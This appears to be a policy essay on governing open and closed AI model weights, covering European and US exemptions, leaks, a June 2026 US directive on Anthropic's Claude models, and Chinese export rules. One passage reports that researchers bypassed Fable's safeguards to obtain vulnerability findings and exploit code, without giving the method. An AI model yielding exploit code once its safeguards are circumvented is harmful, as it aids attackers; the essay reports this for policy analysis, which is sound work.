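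The European code compares capabilities instead, which is closer to the risk, but "less capable" depends on what is measured. Kimi K3 came near the best closed models on general tests but did much worse at exploiting software flaws. A closed model that was weaker than K3 overall but better at hacking might therefore qualify for the exemption if judged on general tests, but not if judged on hacking. A regulator worried about misuse should compare models separately for each danger and keep the security duty wherever the closed model is ahead.

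The American rule never had much effect. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded from then on, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference matters to lawyers, but either way the controls on weights were no longer in operation.

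### When a leak counts as publication

Both exemptions depend on a model being public, so a leak could in principle trigger them. If the weights of the best closed model appeared on BitTorrent, its competitors might be allowed to stop securing their own weaker models, or to export them.

The code does not settle whether a leaked model counts as "publicly available for download". Read literally, the phrase covers any model the public can download, however it became available. LLaMA met that description within a week of its restricted release. On this reading, a leak would free competitors from the duty to secure any model less capable than the leaked one. But the same commitment lists unauthorised release among the harms that security is supposed to prevent, so it would be odd if one company's failure to prevent it excused the others from trying.

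ECCN 4E091 used a narrower test. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that weights counted as published if they were available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. People who download leaked weights can pass them on, but they have no permission to do so. BIS would probably not have counted leaked weights as published, because otherwise a thief could cancel an export control by posting the controlled file online. WilmerHale notes that the exclusion of open-weight models depended on their licence terms, so some deliberate releases might also have failed the test.

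Applying both rules to the five cases from the start shows how much the results depend on a few words. In each case, the model is the best in the world.

| What happens to the model | European code: can competitors stop securing weaker models? | ECCN 4E091: could competitors export less powerful models? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer posts it under a permissive licence | Yes | Yes |
| The developer posts it under a restrictive licence | Yes | Depends on the terms |
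| An employee leaks it onto a file-sharing network | Probably | Probably not |
| A gang steals it and tells nobody | No | No |
| It stays secure, but the hosted service answers nearly any request | No | No |

The first three cases are the same to someone planning a crime. The European code treats them almost alike, as the middle reading of the argument recommends. Under the American rule, the outcome could have depended on the licence, which makes no difference to a criminal.

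Regulators still have good reasons to hesitate before counting a leak. The leaked copy may be worse than the original, as with Miqu, which was a compressed version of Mistral's model. Strong protection against states takes years to build, so a company that relaxes its security may struggle to restore it in time for its next model, which could be better than anything the public has. Once several companies stop guarding their weaker models, those may leak too, and one of them could be better at something nobody tested.

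An agency could deal with most of this by deciding each case itself. It would confirm that people can obtain the leaked model, compare it with the closed models in biology, hacking and other dangerous fields, and announce which duties have lapsed. This would take longer than an automatic exemption, but the delay would burden companies little because they already have the security in place.

### What one foreign release can do

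A foreign developer can trigger the European exemption without a leak. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, every less capable closed model became eligible for the exemption, including models from European and American companies. This applies whether or not Moonshot had signed the code or sells anything in Europe.

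The exemption is sensible for weaker models, because expensive protection adds little if criminals can download a better model from Hugging Face. The code's commitments on risk assessment and incident reporting have no such exemption, which limits the harm it can do. But the level at which European security duties begin now depends on whichever developer in the world is most willing to publish. This moving baseline lowers the protection of closed models as well as the standard for new open ones.

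Foreign open-weight models would weaken a national ban on publishing model weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in late 2024, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. By 2026, their share among the top models was about 61%. If the United States stopped its own developers from publishing, most users of these Chinese models would barely be affected. The ban could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability if an American model were well ahead of every foreign open one.

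### Duties that depend on losing the weights

Some American states instead regulate what a company must do to prevent or report a loss. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The larger developers must publish a plan that covers how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer.

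SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it counts the theft of weights as one only if it results in death or injury. A report would be most useful after a secret theft, which, unlike a public leak, only the company may know about. It could take years to connect such a theft to an injury, if anyone ever can. Requiring developers to report any confirmed theft would at least give the government a chance to prepare.

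Laws of this kind reflect premise 2, since they are based on the assumption that closed weights can escape. But they burden only developers who keep their weights private, because a developer who publishes them has no unreleased file left to secure. If these were the only rules, publishing a dangerous model would be the easiest way to comply with them.

### The June 2026 directive on Claude

In June 2026, the US government restricted a closed model. Anthropic had launched the model on 9 June in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

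Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness.

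The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also write the demonstration code. More than 80 security executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

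If Anthropic's tests are right, the order cut off something that people could also get from a model they had already downloaded. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the tests covered only the findings in Amazon's report. The government may have worried about what else a bypass could unlock, since the model behind Fable was far better at hacking than users could see with the safeguards in place. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the letter reflected "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). The government did not publish that evaluation, so outsiders can't judge whether it justified the order.

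Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June with a second letter, which let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos again. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It had also promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on standards for future releases. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

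The episode shows how completely a developer can withdraw a hosted model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, a letter on 12 June would have been too late to withdraw them. That control also hurt users, who lost the model for 18 days because of a dispute they had no part in.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department based the order on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, because the order covered every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that private letters of this kind are fairly common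 for chips, but that none had been so broad.

The main dispute is whether a foreigner who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export, and companies had relied on those opinions since.

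The government's best reply may be that foreign developers can use distillation, so selling access could gradually hand over the technology. *Harvard Law Review* doubts this argument would succeed. The rules already exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from this kind of export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a conversation with Claude an export.

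The essay credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with another theory, that a model's individual answer might count as controlled technology if someone needed it to build a controlled item. This seems more promising for answers such as detailed instructions for making a weapon. But Lutnick's letter named whole models and did not identify any controlled item.

Congress could settle the question. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a House-passed bill that would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. A court might have ruled sooner, but Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, dropped its 23 June lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI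 Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion in the case, which matters when weighing its criticism of the directive.

American export law generally does not cover published software and technology, partly to protect free speech. *Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic might have used this exception by arguing that its models were widely disseminated. It is unclear whether that argument would have worked for a hosted service, but it is much stronger for weights that anyone can download. The law may therefore give the government more power over a model whose developer screens every request than over an equally capable model that anyone can run without safeguards.

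### American and Chinese policy in late 2026

Official US policy relies on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaims mandatory licensing and invites developers to share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release and to choose trusted partners for early access. Ten days later, Lutnick's letter showed what could happen without a licence. Kessler then told Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers did not cooperate. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers.

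Early testing would be most valuable for open-weight models, because a developer can't correct them after release. But the threat behind the order is strongest against American companies with hosted services. The best open-weight models come from China, where developers have less reason to fear a letter from BIS.

The government can also pressure Chinese developers through the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to listed companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned the list in July, when officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* summarizes Beijing's reply, in which the ministry denied the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Listing Moonshot might make it harder for the company to buy chips and cloud services, but it would not remove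 the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Uren, who reported this, opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models because they are cheap, can run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful to defenders. Microsoft (2026) published a letter in August arguing that open weights help American AI spread through the economy and give users more control over it. Microsoft sells the cloud computing that many companies would use to run such models.

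In 2024, the worry was that American open models would help China. The *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter of NTIA's report warned that countries of concern could use them for military and intelligence work and learn from their design. This could weaken American limits on chip exports. By 2026, much of the debate was about Chinese models that Americans were downloading. A U.S. ban on publishing open models would address only the earlier worry, while banning the use of foreign models would mainly address competition and dependence. Neither ban would keep criminals from getting Chinese models.

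A ban would also have to hold up in court. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether a government could implement one.

China has encouraged open weights but has begun to distinguish between models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a three-tier system. Developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. They see Beijing's support for open weights as partly a response to its shortage of computing power, so the policy could change if the shortage does.

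On 16 October, the Chinese government published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would prohibit or restrict, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

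China's draft defines exports differently from Lutnick's letter. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers deploying models with restricted technology overseas but not providing access through an API. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling API access to foreign customers but would need permission to send them the model. This fits the evidence on misuse better than the American approach, since an API provider can cut off a user. It also suits a government that wants its companies to earn money abroad while keeping their technology at home.

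It is unclear how strictly Beijing will apply the list to open weights. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the American security think tank CNAS, described the draft as a sign that China might be moving away from its long support for open weights. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

### What the main proposals assume

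People who want to change these rules disagree about how dangerous open weights are, and their proposals rely on different parts of the four-step argument.

| Proposal | Position on the premises | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and wait | Leaves premises 2 and 3 open | Evidence of serious risk arrives in time to act on it |
| Review open and closed models equally | Accepts premise 1, and needs a demanding form of premise 3 only if it expects equal results | Reviewers test open models as an attacker would modify them |
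| Control chokepoints | Accepts premise 1 | People who misuse models depend on something a government can restrict |
| Limit the release of the most capable models | Accepts premise 1 but rejects the demanding form of premise 3 | Other developers don't publish equally capable models soon |
| Give vetted users access | Rejects the demanding forms of premises 2 and 3 | Providers can choose users well and keep the weights secure |

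NTIA's 2024 advice to monitor open weights was reasonable when the best open models could do little that worried security experts. It is harder to defend for hacking risks now that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits without help. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) warns that policy has not kept pace with the risk from malicious non-state groups. That concern fits the middle reading, because these groups are more likely than states to depend on a model that anyone can download.

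Monitoring can still work if a government decides beforehand how it would respond to a bad result. For example, it could announce that it will ask developers to delay publication once a closed model passes a certain biology test. Open models would probably not have reached that level yet, so the government would have some months to act. Without such a commitment, monitoring mostly records decisions that nobody can reverse.

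Equal review is the proposal closest to step 4, and Meta asked for something like it in 2024. It can take two forms. If reviewers apply the same checklist to every model and give credit for refusals and monitoring, an open model may pass because of safeguards that users will remove within days. If they instead assess how much harm each form of release could cause, they will have to assume that the open model's refusals are gone. A model may then pass as a hosted service and fail as a download, even though the procedure is the same for both. The second version does not need premise 3, and it still allows a strict verdict on a carelessly run hosted service such as Grok.

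The European code already calls for developers of models with systemic risk to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. The reliability of that decision depends largely on how thoroughly they assess the risk, and few open developers have published tests of what an attacker could do with the weights.

Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One obvious candidate is the moment before publication, when a single company still holds the weights. Chips and hosting companies are others, because most people who use a model the size of Kimi K3 have to rent the hardware or pay a host. A government could require those companies to check their customers and screen requests.

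These later chokepoints work better for large models than for small ones. They would do little about an eight-billion-parameter model on a laptop or an adapted image model on a home computer, and they would have less effect over time as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models. Publication is the only chokepoint left for models that can already run on ordinary hardware.

Limits triggered by a model's capability would use that chokepoint directly. Özcan and colleagues propose a version in which developers release models in tiers, alongside investment in technical safeguards and society's defences. Cheung and Wang expect similar tiers in China. Such a limit wouldn't affect most open models, so it would burden researchers and small companies far less than a general ban. But it requires a test that governments trust and developers can't easily game. CAISI's and AISI's assessments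 of Kimi K3 differed from its results on general benchmarks, which shows that the choice of test can change the result.

A limit in one country delays access only until a developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent model. For GLM-5.3, that delay would have been at least seven weeks. If the United States and China both limited their most dangerous models, the delay could be much longer, because nearly all the leading developers work in those two countries. Their governments have different reasons for wanting control, and Chinese security reviewers might focus on national secrets and give little attention to whether foreigners could misuse the model. Still, each country would have less to lose from a limit if the other applied one too.

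The remaining proposal is to offer dangerous abilities to vetted users instead of withholding them from everyone or publishing them. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and the June executive order supports the approach through its trusted partners. The approach depends on closed access being reasonably secure, and one careless contractor can let outsiders in, as happened with Mythos Preview. But a provider can remove an intruder from a hosted service and can admit people whom ordinary safeguards would block, such as Hugging Face's investigators.

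The hardest question for this approach is who chooses the users. After the June directive, foreign companies had good reason to doubt they could rely on American hosted models. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the next day and promoted it as a model that borders could not cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the directive. The directive can't have been the reason for building the model, which would have taken much longer than a day, but it certainly made the sales pitch more convincing. Singapore has built its national model on Alibaba's Qwen, as the United Arab Emirates has done with K2-Think.

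For such countries, a copy of the weights is insurance against another government's decisions. If China restricts open releases while the US can switch off hosted models, these countries may have to accept weaker models or pay to train their own. They would find a system of vetted access easier to accept if it included notice before a cut-off, published reasons and a way to appeal. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which ended the dispute with Anthropic, included none of these.
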